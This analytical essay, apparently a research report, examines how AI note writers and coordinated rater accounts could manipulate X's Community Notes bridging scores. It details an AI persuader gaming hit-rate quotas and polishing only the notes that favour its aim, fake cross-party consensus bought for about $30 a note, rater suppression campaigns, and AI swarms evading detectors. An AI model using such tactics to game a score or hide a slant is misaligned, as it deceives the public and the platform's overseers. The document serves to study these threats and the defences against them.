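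A persuader could also exploit its good record, roughly as Sobel describes. If its hit rate on easy subjects were 25%, it could devote a quarter of its notes to a subject where the rate was only 5% and still average 20%. It could then write 125 of these less promising notes a day without losing any of its quota. But a persuader that steers opinion with accurate, well-liked notes never has to sacrifice its record, since each of those notes improves it.

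### DiResta's election bot

Outsiders find it harder to build such a record than the rules suggest. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that looks for requests for notes about American elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and DiResta approves each note before submission.

The bot often can't reach the best evidence. State and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, and so do social platforms, where election officials often post their explanations. The bot could read posts on X if DiResta paid for access. Otherwise it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere. When a rumor is new, there may be nothing to find until someone with local knowledge investigates. On Election Day, the officials who know the answer are busy running the election.

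DiResta found that even a writer who had the facts might not win over raters with an accurate, neutrally worded note. A persuader with no particular rumor to correct could avoid much of this trouble by choosing subjects with accessible sources and less partisan raters.

A writer that covers only elections would get a smaller quota. About 7% of notes on the 2024 American election reached Helpful status. A writer with a 7% hit rate could post 29 notes a day, compared with 500 for one that kept to easier subjects and reached 20%.

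Morris finds a similar problem with reputation in general. An honest adviser who wants people to listen in the future may withhold a true statement if it sounds like something a biased adviser would say. Concern for reputation restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them, but it can also keep honest advisers from sharing useful information. On X, the hit rate likewise gives honest AI writers a reason to avoid the subjects on which people most need corrections.

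### One operator behind most of the notes

AI note writing quickly became concentrated. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November 2025 an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since September 1, more than any other contributor, human or AI. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the same account had written the false draft about the "No Kings" video, so one well-publicized error didn't keep it from the top position.

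In May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, and Indicator described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. That fall, Miller and colleagues' paper and code showed that X itself ran most of the successful accounts. DiResta and Indicator's staff calculated that six accounts powered by X's Community Writer wrote 55% of all Helpful notes in September and more than 90% of all notes proposed by AI writers.

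Human note writing was already fairly concentrated. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of Helpful notes since 2024. But that 1% is well over a thousand people, whose biases can partly cancel out, while six accounts running the same program are likely to cover the same posts and rely on the same sources.

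Suppose each author has a random slant with a standard deviation of 1. If a thousand independent authors write equal numbers of notes, the average slant readers see will typically be about 0.03 from neutral. If one operator writes 55% of the notes, all with the same slant, the typical distance is at least 0.55. Real authors aren't independent, so the true difference is smaller, but a shared slant would still matter far more under one operator.

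This calculation is about risk and isn't evidence that the Community Writer has a political slant. R Street likewise warns that a few high-volume operators could introduce a consistent bias, but doesn't report that any have. A slant could arise unintentionally from the underlying model or the mix of posts in the feeds.

In June 2026, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no proposed note from a human, so raters saw no human note that might have mentioned what the AI left out. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and didn't feel the need to write another. It may also be that nobody would have written a note on those posts anyway.

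### When opinion changes the measure

X estimates rater factors from past ratings, so a campaign that had a lasting effect on how people rate notes would also change which notes count as bridging.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to another road. Retraining the model on the new behavior changes its predictions, which changes the behavior again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, behavior doesn't respond too strongly to the model. That model is the best one for the behavior it has produced, but a different model might have led to a better result.

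Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in Community Notes, so we can only infer its effects there from the formula. Suppose there are thirty raters at −0.5 and thirty at +0.5, with a baseline of 0.2 and no regularization. A certain kind of note gets 80% approval in the first camp and 20% in the second, so it scores 0.30 and fails. A campaign then persuades twelve raters in the second camp, who then approve of these notes at the first camp's rate. Approval in the second camp rises to 44%, and this kind of note now scores 0.42 and passes.

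The later effect depends on how broadly the twelve have changed their minds. If they now rate all notes as the first camp does, the model will eventually move them to −0.5. Approval in the two camps then returns to 80% and 20%, and the notes fail again. If they have changed their minds on only one subject, their other ratings keep them near +0.5, and the model still counts their approval as agreement across the divide. The formula therefore gives some protection when raters change their politics entirely, but little when they shift slowly on a single question.

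If AI writers filled the system with notes that nearly everyone liked, the average rating would rise, and a note would need more approval to reach 0.40. The Community Writer also learns from past outcomes, including those of its own notes, so it may reinforce the preferences of the raters who happened to respond to those notes. How much this matters depends on how much notes change opinion, and the known effects of bridging content on political attitudes are small.

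### Limits on a patient persuader

A persuader that submits ten times as many notes may mostly add to the number waiting for ratings, because rater attention is scarce. DiResta and Indicator's staff report that 88% of notes have no verdict, a share that has changed little in three years, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues find 87.1% for notes written since the start of 2024. Some of these notes have divided raters, but many have too few ratings.

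Selective writers earn more Helpful notes from the same number of ratings. In R Street's data, raters supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that reached Helpful status, compared with 908 for each human one, though the choice of posts explains part of the difference. A good record can also attract attention, because X prioritizes "top writers" in its notifications. These writers need a lifetime hit rate of 4% and a net total of ten Helpful notes. But more attention doesn't help when raters are deadlocked, as with the Los Angeles election claim, where dozens of corrections failed.

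X also cuts the quota of writers whose notes do badly. If at least three of a writer's last five verdicts are "not helpful", the limit falls to five notes a day. If at least eight of the last ten are, it falls to two. These cuts take effect quickly but depend only on recent verdicts, whereas the listener in Sobel's model never trusts a liar again. Only notes that raters firmly rejected count towards the cuts, not those that divided the camps and remain undecided.

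Real-time ratings may weaken the penalty further. A writer that sees a note rated poorly can delete it before the verdict, as the Community Writer often does. The deleted note still lowers the hit rate, because X keeps it in the total, but it doesn't count as "not helpful". Writers earn access to these ratings with a good record, so the accounts with the largest quotas are also the best able to avoid cuts.

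Human writers give AI writers some competition. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI note, and Miller and colleagues say people often do well on fast-moving or nuanced subjects. But new authors have become less likely to stay. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

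If AI notes crowd out human ones, more authors might get discouraged and leave. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing new authors whose first notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 threshold. They estimated that publication increased the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a 3.3-point fall to a 23.5-point rise, so the effect is uncertain.

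Public data may be the strongest check on a patient persuader. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used X's published data and code to recalculate scores, although this takes a lot of computing power. AI accounts are labeled in the data, so outsiders can examine each one's whole record. R Street did so and found that two AI writers had much lower success rates than the average human writer.

High volume makes a slant easier to detect. Suppose a neutral writer would correct exaggerated claims about AI's harms and benefits equally often, while a persuader splits its corrections 60 to 40. About 100 notes are enough to detect this with the usual statistical confidence. A 55 to 45 split takes about 400, which a writer at the maximum quota would produce in less than a day. The auditor would still need to know what a neutral writer would have done with the same posts. Another AI writer with access to the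 same feed could help by recording the posts the first one skipped.

An audit of this kind can find a pattern without identifying who is responsible. R Street could not determine who operated the AI accounts it studied, and the data had been public for about a year before outsiders learned that X was behind most of the successful ones. If a persuader divided its notes among several accounts, auditors would have to work out which accounts were connected before they could see the full pattern.

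## Manufactured agreement among raters

AI note writers can't submit ratings, but a persuader can rate notes through ordinary accounts. An operator who controls enough of these accounts can make a note gain or lose Helpful status without changing what independent readers think of it.

### How one operator can look like two sides

X infers each rater's factor from past ratings, so one operator could run accounts that the model places on opposite sides. When those accounts approve the same note, the formula counts this as agreement across the divide, even though only one person or program has judged the note. Bridging still makes fraud harder than majority voting does, because the formula discounts approval from accounts that all rate alike.

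Selvam and colleagues measured how much protection this gives. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for X, and the company added a new safeguard before they published. In their simulation, 100 accounts under common control got rater factors from about −0.4 to +0.4, while real raters' factors range from roughly −1 to +1. The team then calculated how many added ratings each note less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, would need to pass 0.40. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

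| Notes included | Using rater factors reached in the simulation | Using the full range of rater factors |
|---|---|---|
| Score below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Score below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Score below 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 10.7%" assumes that the operator can reach positions that the simulated accounts did not. With the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. In both cases, the operator could not change the outcome for notes that raters had firmly rejected.

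Notes just short of the threshold are much easier to lift over it. Based on the figures, fewer than ten ratings could lift roughly half of the notes between the median and 0.40. A persuader that writes reasonably good notes will have many in that range, since the supernotes in De and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.32. It could therefore rely on its writing for most of the score and on a few controlled accounts for the rest.

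Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 a note. X requires raters to have a verified phone number, so the estimate includes a $3 monthly prepaid plan for each of ten accounts, plus five cents of labor per rating. It covers only one month, although accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate. But an operator could spread the cost by using the same accounts on many notes.

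The estimate applies to the basic formula without X's other safeguards, and it treats the existing ratings as fixed. On the real platform, a note that becomes visible attracts more ratings, and a poor one may soon lose its status unless the operator keeps adding support. But the search for the smallest number of ratings was only approximate, which makes the attack look harder than it is. The team also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, so an auditor can't assume that only favorable ratings help a note.

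### How many raters it takes to suppress notes

A persuader may care more about keeping notes off its own posts. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated data, because nobody knows the true quality of real notes or the motives of real raters. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true helpfulness and tilt, and matched the pattern of ratings to X's data. They then ran X's published code and checked which notes it got wrong.

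The code made many errors even when every rater was honest. If everyone rated every note, it left only 1.3% of the deserving notes unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings, it generally left more than 40% unpublished, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those it published did not deserve to appear.

These error rates can overstate the problem, because a note that should score 0.39 but scores 0.41 counts as a full error. In a simulation without polarization or bad raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

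Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who voted down notes they recognized as good enough to publish. In one version, the bad raters did this only to notes that tilted one way. Once they made up about 5% of all raters, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20%, none of the targeted notes that deserved to be published were published, while notes with the opposite tilt were unaffected. If honest raters were polarized or tended to rate notes from one side, a smaller share of bad raters, in some cases only 5%, could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

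X filters out raters who often disagree with the verdicts. This works while bad raters are few, but enough of them can change the verdicts, which makes their own records look good. When bad raters opposed all good notes instead of only one side's, the filter failed once they reached about 12%.

X's data from June 2025 contained 1,153,498 raters, so 5 to 20% of raters would be about 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. At $3 each, they would cost about $173,000 to $692,000 a month.

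That is what it takes to suppress a whole class of notes across the platform, but blocking one note takes far fewer accounts. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so bad raters supplied only about 5 to 18 ratings per note. An operator interested in a few dozen posts could use the same accounts on all of them.

### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

A small group seems to have done this during the 2024 British general election. Indicator identified five accounts that worked together against notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

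Notes on the 84 posts lost Helpful status more often than usual. This suggests the group had an effect, though other Conservative supporters may also have voted against the same notes. The group did not always succeed, and some of its objections were reasonable. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and they may have belonged to five people who simply agreed with each other. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political purposes.

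If the formula classified the five accounts as Conservative supporters, their negative ratings lowered approval on that side, so the group didn't need to fake disagreement. The Telegram appeals described in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) worked the same way, but relied on real followers instead of a small team.

### The influence of very active raters

A few accounts can strongly affect the results without coordinating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that 20% of the raters had supplied about 80% of the ratings. They then removed the most active raters and reran X's published code.

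Removing the ten most active raters caused 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes (about 3%) to lose that status, and another 7,768 notes stopped being rated not helpful. Of the notes rated not helpful before or after removing the 10,000 most active raters, who are still less than 1% of all raters, only 69% had that status both times.

The most active raters are also more partisan. Nudo and colleagues estimated each rater's leaning from whether they tended to defend or criticize posts by Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth divided more sharply into two camps than the rest did, and leaned more Republican. Active raters also returned to notes on posts by the same authors more often than they would have by chance.

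This isn't evidence of fraud, since many of the 4,587 notes were probably close to the threshold and the ten raters may be conscientious volunteers. But bridging works best when many independent people judge a note, and the verdict may instead depend on a few people who rate thousands of notes and have strong political views.

### What AI swarms could add

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. They expect such swarms to create a "synthetic consensus that appears to bridge these divides". People are often influenced by what others seem to believe, so thousands of apparently independent accounts could persuade them that both parties already agree.

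Their article is about social media in general, but it raises a problem that also applies to ratings. A crowd can judge better than an expert if its members judge independently. When one operator controls many of the members, their agreement adds almost no information.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are designed and run. They also mention evidence that earlier campaigns had limited reach. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the technology they need was improving quickly.

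AI may help a fraudulent rater less than it helps a fraudulent writer, because a rating takes one click and needs no persuasive text. Selvam and colleagues estimate that labor accounts for only 50 cents of the $30.50. Automating it would save little, and the operator would still need ten phone numbers. AI could be more useful for avoiding detection. Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by their similar behavior, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their behavior enough to evade older detectors.

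One defense they propose is stronger proof that a real person is behind each account, with periodic checks and the option to post anonymously. They acknowledge that millions of people have no identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, and don't expect any defense to stop every attack.

### X's safeguards against coordinated rating

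X runs several checks on top of the formula, and Selvam and colleagues describe four that apply directly to fake agreement.

- X looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change. In May 2025, according to BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), X extended this detection to coordination between note writers and raters.

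- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from raters with positive factors and four from raters with negative factors, and sometimes more.

- X recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note has to collect more ratings before it can appear.

- X also calculates a score using only ratings that it solicited from contributors. If this differs too much from the ordinary score, the note can't get Helpful status.

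Requiring a minimum number of raters from each side does little to stop synthetic consensus, since the operator already has accounts on both sides. It is more useful against a one-sided campaign to promote a note. Detecting correlated raters is a better defense, especially if the operator reuses accounts. Ten accounts approving the same note once may look like coincidence, but the pattern becomes clearer if they keep approving the same notes. To avoid this, the operator needs more accounts or more varied behavior, both of which take more work.

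The check on active raters resembles Nudo and colleagues' experiment. With 1.3 million raters, 0.1% is about 1,300 people. The check limits how far an operator can rely on a few very active accounts, but an operator with many moderately active accounts would avoid it.

Detection can also mistake honest raters for coordinated ones. Genuine supporters of a cause often arrive together and rate the same notes, particularly after someone with a large following mentions those notes. Schroeder and colleagues point out that such bursts are hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. A detector strict enough to catch careful operators would also discard honest ratings.

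Meta has some similar protections. It requires accounts to be more than six months old and doesn't count a contributor's ratings until that person has submitted ten. But it accepts two-factor authentication instead of a verified phone number, so Selvam and colleagues' cost estimate may not apply. Meta also started with X's open-source scoring algorithm but now measures "helpfulness" and "consensus" separately and combines them, according to the *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) it sent to its Oversight Board. The percentages from X's data may therefore be wrong for Facebook and Instagram.

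### Why random sampling raises the cost most

The attack that Selvam and colleagues studied depends on whether operators can choose which notes their accounts rate. If a platform counted only ratings from a random sample of contributors, most of an operator's accounts would be useless for any particular note. With a 1% sample, the operator would need 1,000 accounts to expect ten to be selected.

The cost model multiplies the number of accounts by the price of each, then adds the cost of casting the ratings. The table applies this model to several possible defenses, starting from an attack that needs ten ratings.

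| Change | Accounts needed | Estimated cost per note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $30.50 |
| Casting a rating costs ten times as much | 10 | $35.00 |
| Each account costs twice as much | 10 | $60.50 |
| The attack needs twice as many ratings | 20 | $61.00 |
| Only a 1% sample counts | 1,000 | $3,000.50 |

The other defenses also inconvenience honest contributors. Puzzles that block automated programs make rating slower for everyone. Stricter identity checks exclude people who can't pass them, and requiring more ratings delays useful notes. Under X's version of sampling, anyone can still rate any note. X only compares the overall score with the score from contributors it asked to rate the note, through notifications or a feed called "Needs Your Help".

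A persuader that doesn't mind which of its notes pass could wait for a favorable draw, but this doesn't greatly reduce the number of accounts it needs. With 500 accounts and a 1% sample, ten or more of them would be sampled for only about 3% of notes. To be 95% sure of having ten in the sample for a particular note, the persuader would need almost 1,600 accounts.

The hundredfold increase holds only if the operator still needs ten ratings within the sample. A small sample also contains fewer honest ratings, so fewer fake ones might be enough to change the score. A low response rate would also help the operator. If only one honest contributor in 20 answers a request, while the operator's accounts always answer, each fake account supplies as many ratings, on average, as 20 honest contributors. X would need many willing raters for sampling to work as well as the model implies.

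A government or large company could easily afford $3,000, and it could reuse the 1,000 accounts on other notes. Reuse would give X more data for detecting the accounts, so sampling works better when combined with the check for correlated ratings. Selvam and colleagues use the 1% rate as an illustration, and they don't report how often the new check has stopped an attack on X.

### Blocking compared with promoting

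Under the basic formula, a note's score is almost as easy to raise as to lower. Suppose a note has 20 ratings from each of two opposed camps, with a baseline of 0.2 and no regularization. If 70% of each camp approves, the note scores 0.50, and nine more "not helpful" ratings from one camp would bring it below the 0.40 threshold. If only half of each camp approves, it scores 0.30, and ten more "helpful" ratings, split evenly between the camps, would raise it to the threshold.

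In practice, blocking a note is easier than promoting one. Partisans can block openly from their own side, whereas promotion usually requires support that appears to come from both sides. Most of X's extra checks withhold Helpful status when something looks wrong, which makes it harder to promote a bad note but doesn't protect a good one. Some notes have to drop below 0.39 instead of 0.40 before they lose Helpful status, but in the example this requires only one more hostile rating. Another rule makes blocking easier by raising the threshold to 0.50 if a note receives many tags for faults such as unreliable sources.

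Notes also stay hidden by default, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that those on divisive subjects seldom reach Helpful status, so a blocker often only has to preserve a deadlock. If the blocker succeeds, fewer people see the note, so fewer can correct the result with new ratings. Promoting a note successfully makes it visible, which attracts scrutiny. X normally locks a note's status after two weeks, so a blocker doesn't have to keep going indefinitely.

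The documented cases also involve blocking. The British accounts and the Telegram channels both tried to remove notes from posts they supported, with some apparent success. No comparable public case shows controlled accounts lifting a misleading note to Helpful status on X, although successful fraud would be hard to detect. The evidence that such accounts could promote a note comes from Selvam and colleagues' simulation. They also simulated the reverse and found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many Helpful notes below the threshold, but this too left out X's other safeguards.

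Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes on one side. In their simulation, the publication rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%, while the rate for other notes rose slightly. But the platform would need a reliable way to tell which notes belong to which side, and the algorithm's inferred note factors were often inaccurate.

Solicited ratings could also help prevent blocking. If a note's overall score fell but the contributors X had asked to rate it still approved of it, X could keep the note visible while collecting more ratings. The version that Selvam and colleagues describe only withholds Helpful status, so it protects against synthetic consensus but not against a campaign like the one in Britain.

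## How informative the score remains under pressure, and which designs help

Helpfulness hacking may become more common once writers compete for a high bridging score. A simple model shows how quickly the score could then lose its value and which changes to the system would matter most.

### A model of quality and appeal

Suppose that score = quality + appeal, where appeal is everything that raises approval without improving the note. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 4 for quality and 1 for appeal. Quality then accounts for four fifths of the variation in scores, so a note that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality of 2.4 above average. (These points are not on the Community Notes scale.)

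If optimization raises the variance of appeal to 16, quality accounts for only one fifth of the variation. The expected quality of the same note falls to 0.6, and the chance that it is worse than the average note rises from 0.4% to 37%.

The score becomes less informative because writers become more unequal in appeal. If every writer gained the same 2 points of appeal, the ranking of notes wouldn't change, and a note 3 points above the new average would still have an expected quality of 2.4. A fixed threshold would let through some worse notes, but X's formula partly corrects for this by subtracting raters' general tendency to approve. AI writing may therefore reduce the score's usefulness most while only some writers use it well.

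*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in the quality that a decision maker wants to measure and in their ability to game the measure. The more the decision depends on the measure, the more they game it and the less informative it becomes. Frankel and Kartik show that the decision maker should commit to relying on the measure less than it seems to justify.

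To see why, suppose a platform wants each note's visibility to match its quality, and sets visibility by multiplying the score by a weight *w*. Quality again has a variance of 4. If the score has no influence, writers don't bother with appeal. As the weight rises, so does the standard deviation of appeal, which equals 4*w*. The platform's average squared error is then 4(1 − *w*)² + 16*w*⁴.

| How the platform sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
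|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 4.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed the score | 1 | 16.00 |
| Keeps updating the weight until it stops changing | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.42 | 1.84 |

A platform that relies on old data does worse than one that ignores the score. The best weight is slightly lower than the one repeated updating produces. Keeping it there takes some discipline, because the new data would seem to justify a weight of 0.59.

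In Community Notes, a note scoring just above 0.40 can reach everyone, while one just below reaches almost nobody. X's quotas for AI writers also rise steeply with the hit rate. Quotas that rose more gradually would reduce the reward for gaming, but they would also hold back honest writers with good records.

### What the model leaves out

Quality and appeal may not be independent. A writer with a weak case has more reason to polish it, which would make the correlation negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to cover such cases. The table shows the expected quality of a note that scores 3 points above average, calculated with the standard formula for correlated normal variables.

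| Correlation between quality and appeal | Appeal variance of 1 | Appeal variance of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.75 | 3.75 | −0.75 |

When appeal varies little, a negative correlation between appeal and quality makes a high score stronger evidence of quality, because the note probably earned it without much appeal. When appeal varies a lot, a correlation of −0.5 makes the score uninformative about quality, and at −0.75 high-scoring notes are worse than average. A platform can't tell from approval data alone which case applies to it, so it needs an independent measure of quality.

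The normal distribution also rules out notes with extremely high appeal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that this assumption matters a great deal. If appeal is normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. If extreme values are more common for appeal than for quality, that correlation can become negative, in which case pushing the score higher does harm.

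For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest not selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the overall correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.9, the minimum is almost half of all candidates. Roughly one note in ten reaches Helpful status, and selecting that small a fraction would require a correlation of about 0.995. Community Notes is probably safer than this suggests, because no rating can exceed 1 and a single note can't have unlimited appeal.

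The model also treats quality as a single number and assumes that optimization never improves it. A persuader could select notes that each score well on quality because they are individually fair, even though the selection as a whole is slanted. But competition for a high score may also lead some writers to do better research.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one. All four can affect a bridging score.

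- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and irrelevant appeal. The model above describes this variant, and no imperfect measure can avoid it. It also explains why the best of 100 drafts on a simulated jury tends to disappoint with real raters.

- Extremal: optimization produces cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship. Human volunteers' notes about vaccines were very accurate, but that finding may not carry over to notes from a model trained on ratings.

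- Causal: a feature goes along with quality without producing it. Careful writers tend to cite respected outlets, so raters learn to like such citations. A careless writer can add the same link without becoming more careful.

- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. This can involve any of the other three mechanisms.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early experimental study of AI systems optimizing against a learned score, did not cover adversarial manipulation of the score because the models of the time were too weak to attempt it. According to the paper, its results might not hold for more capable models.

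Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the adversarial variant suggests a tactic that an audit of submitted notes could easily miss. A persuader could write equal numbers of accurate notes for and against its aim but polish only the favorable ones. If 15% of the favorable notes and 5% of the others reach Helpful status, three quarters of its notes that readers see will favor its aim. Because the platform's selection creates this slant, auditors would have to compare the success rates of the two groups to find it.

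### When accuracy is the cheapest way to win

Some efforts to raise a score are what its designers want. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can encourage real improvement instead of gaming.

They use the example of a student whose teacher grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both grades, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test grade alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework grade alone. Each trick raises its own grade more than studying does. But if the grades count equally toward a total, studying adds 4 points an hour and either trick adds 3.

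To match an hour of study, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which saves no time. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the two together would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting of the grades could get the student to spend all the time studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, some weighting will encourage the desired effort if and only if no mixture of other efforts gets equally good grades in less time.

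In bridging, approval from the left and approval from the right are like the teacher's two grades. Checking the facts should raise both, while flattering one camp raises only that camp's approval and probably lowers the other's. Bridging can therefore favor accuracy even if flattery works better on each camp separately.

Bridging makes one-sided tricks less rewarding but does nothing about tricks that please both camps. If an hour of polishing adds 3 points of approval on each side and an hour of fact-checking adds 2, polishing raises the score more, however the platform weights the camps. The score therefore stays informative if accuracy is the easiest way to win approval from both sides.

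AI makes both polishing and research easier, so its effect on this condition isn't obvious. Better wording can improve a 280-character note only so much, and once all the competing notes are polished, better evidence may be the only way to stand out. The gains from better wording have been small so far. This is less reassuring when a persuader wants to spread a particular false claim, because research can't make the claim true. The outcome then depends on whether polish and misleading evidence are enough to persuade the raters.

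### A comparison with clickbait

Engagement ranking has a similar problem. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement by improving their content or by using tricks such as sensational headlines. Users dislike the tricks and leave if the content isn't worth their time.

In this model, the content with the most tricks also tends to have the highest quality, because creators have to compensate users for the annoyance. Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in Twitter data. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what people see, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. Engagement ranking can also leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

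The link between tricks and quality probably doesn't carry over to notes, because it depends on users noticing the tricks and disliking them. A calm tone or a familiar source is pleasant to read, so a writer can use either to hide a weak argument without having to offer better evidence in return, unless raters notice the trick.

### Which signals resist manipulation

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open question which bridging signals best resist strategic manipulation. They also ask what "bridging-bait" would look like, and worry that rewarding approval from both sides might fill feeds with cat memes. No one seems to have directly answered the manipulation question since. Later studies estimate how hard it is to manipulate one signal, the ratings in Community Notes, but don't compare it with other signals.

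The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five experimental feeds that used different signals, so the signals can be roughly compared. The table shows how each feed changed the index of hostility between supporters of the two parties, according to Stray and colleagues.

| Feed | How it chose or ranked posts | Change in hostility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |
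| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised posts that text classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and lowered insulting or outraged ones | −0.042 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised the constructive posts only | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Added posts that a language model predicted both parties would value | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives departed from type | Not significant |

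All five estimates pointed toward less hostility, but the experiment was too small to show which feed worked best. Still, the two feeds with clear effects would face very different kinds of manipulation.

A text classifier is probably the easiest signal to optimize against. Anyone with access to it can score thousands of drafts without waiting for human reactions, and a persuader can express almost any opinion in a compassionate, curious tone. The language model behind Diverse Approval has the same weakness. Add News is much harder to game by writing, because a post has to come from a listed source. But somebody has to choose the list, and Community Notes became popular partly because it avoided giving anyone that authority. Real ratings fall in between. Faking them costs money and collecting them takes time, but style still affects them.

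Ovadya and Thorburn recommend a broad set of measures, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several to average out their errors. Averaging works only if the measures have different weaknesses. If five surveys all produced higher scores for a reassuring tone, they would share most of their error, and averaging them would remove little of it.

### What the field trials leave untested

The trial also measured how bridging affects time spent on a platform and users' experience. Across all five feeds, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Only Diverse Approval reduced time spent on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. They also became somewhat more trusting of other people in general.

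The effects on hostility are similar to those in earlier work. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point change on the warmth scale with the 2.1-point change that Piccardi and colleagues found in a ten-day experiment that moved polarizing posts down people's feeds on X.

Neither experiment tested the signals under pressure. Stray and colleagues changed what several thousand people saw, but this gave politicians, journalists and influencers no reason to write differently. They expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits, because creators would produce more constructive content to reach an audience. A persuader would have the same incentive, so the trial can't show whether the signals would still work once people wrote to score well on them.

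*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announces GreenEarth, an open-source project to build recommendation software for Bluesky and related apps. If enough people adopted its feeds, researchers could test whether posts that rank well after a year still reduce hostility as much as those that ranked well at the start.

### More than one axis of disagreement

Adding a second axis to the formula would help against aims that don't divide left from right. On X's single axis, as in the earlier example, a note that serves such an aim can barely pass, with a score of 0.40, when a third of raters reject it and 90% of the rest approve. If the formula recognized the objectors as a camp and gave the two camps equal weight, the score would fall to 0.25.

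Andreou and Sirivianos's results suggest that a usable second axis exists, but it helps only if the objectors already disagree with other raters often enough for the model to detect them. If nobody has noticed what a persuader is doing, there is no disagreement to measure. Someone also has to decide which divisions matter. Ovadya and Thorburn give librarians and people who like fishing as an example of groups whose differences don't need bridging.

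A second axis would also leave more notes undecided, making it even harder to get notes on subjects where that is already difficult. If X applied its minimum of four helpful ratings per side to all four combinations of two axes, a note would need at least 16 helpful ratings instead of eight. The median AI note in Li and Bakker's field test had only 22 ratings of any kind.

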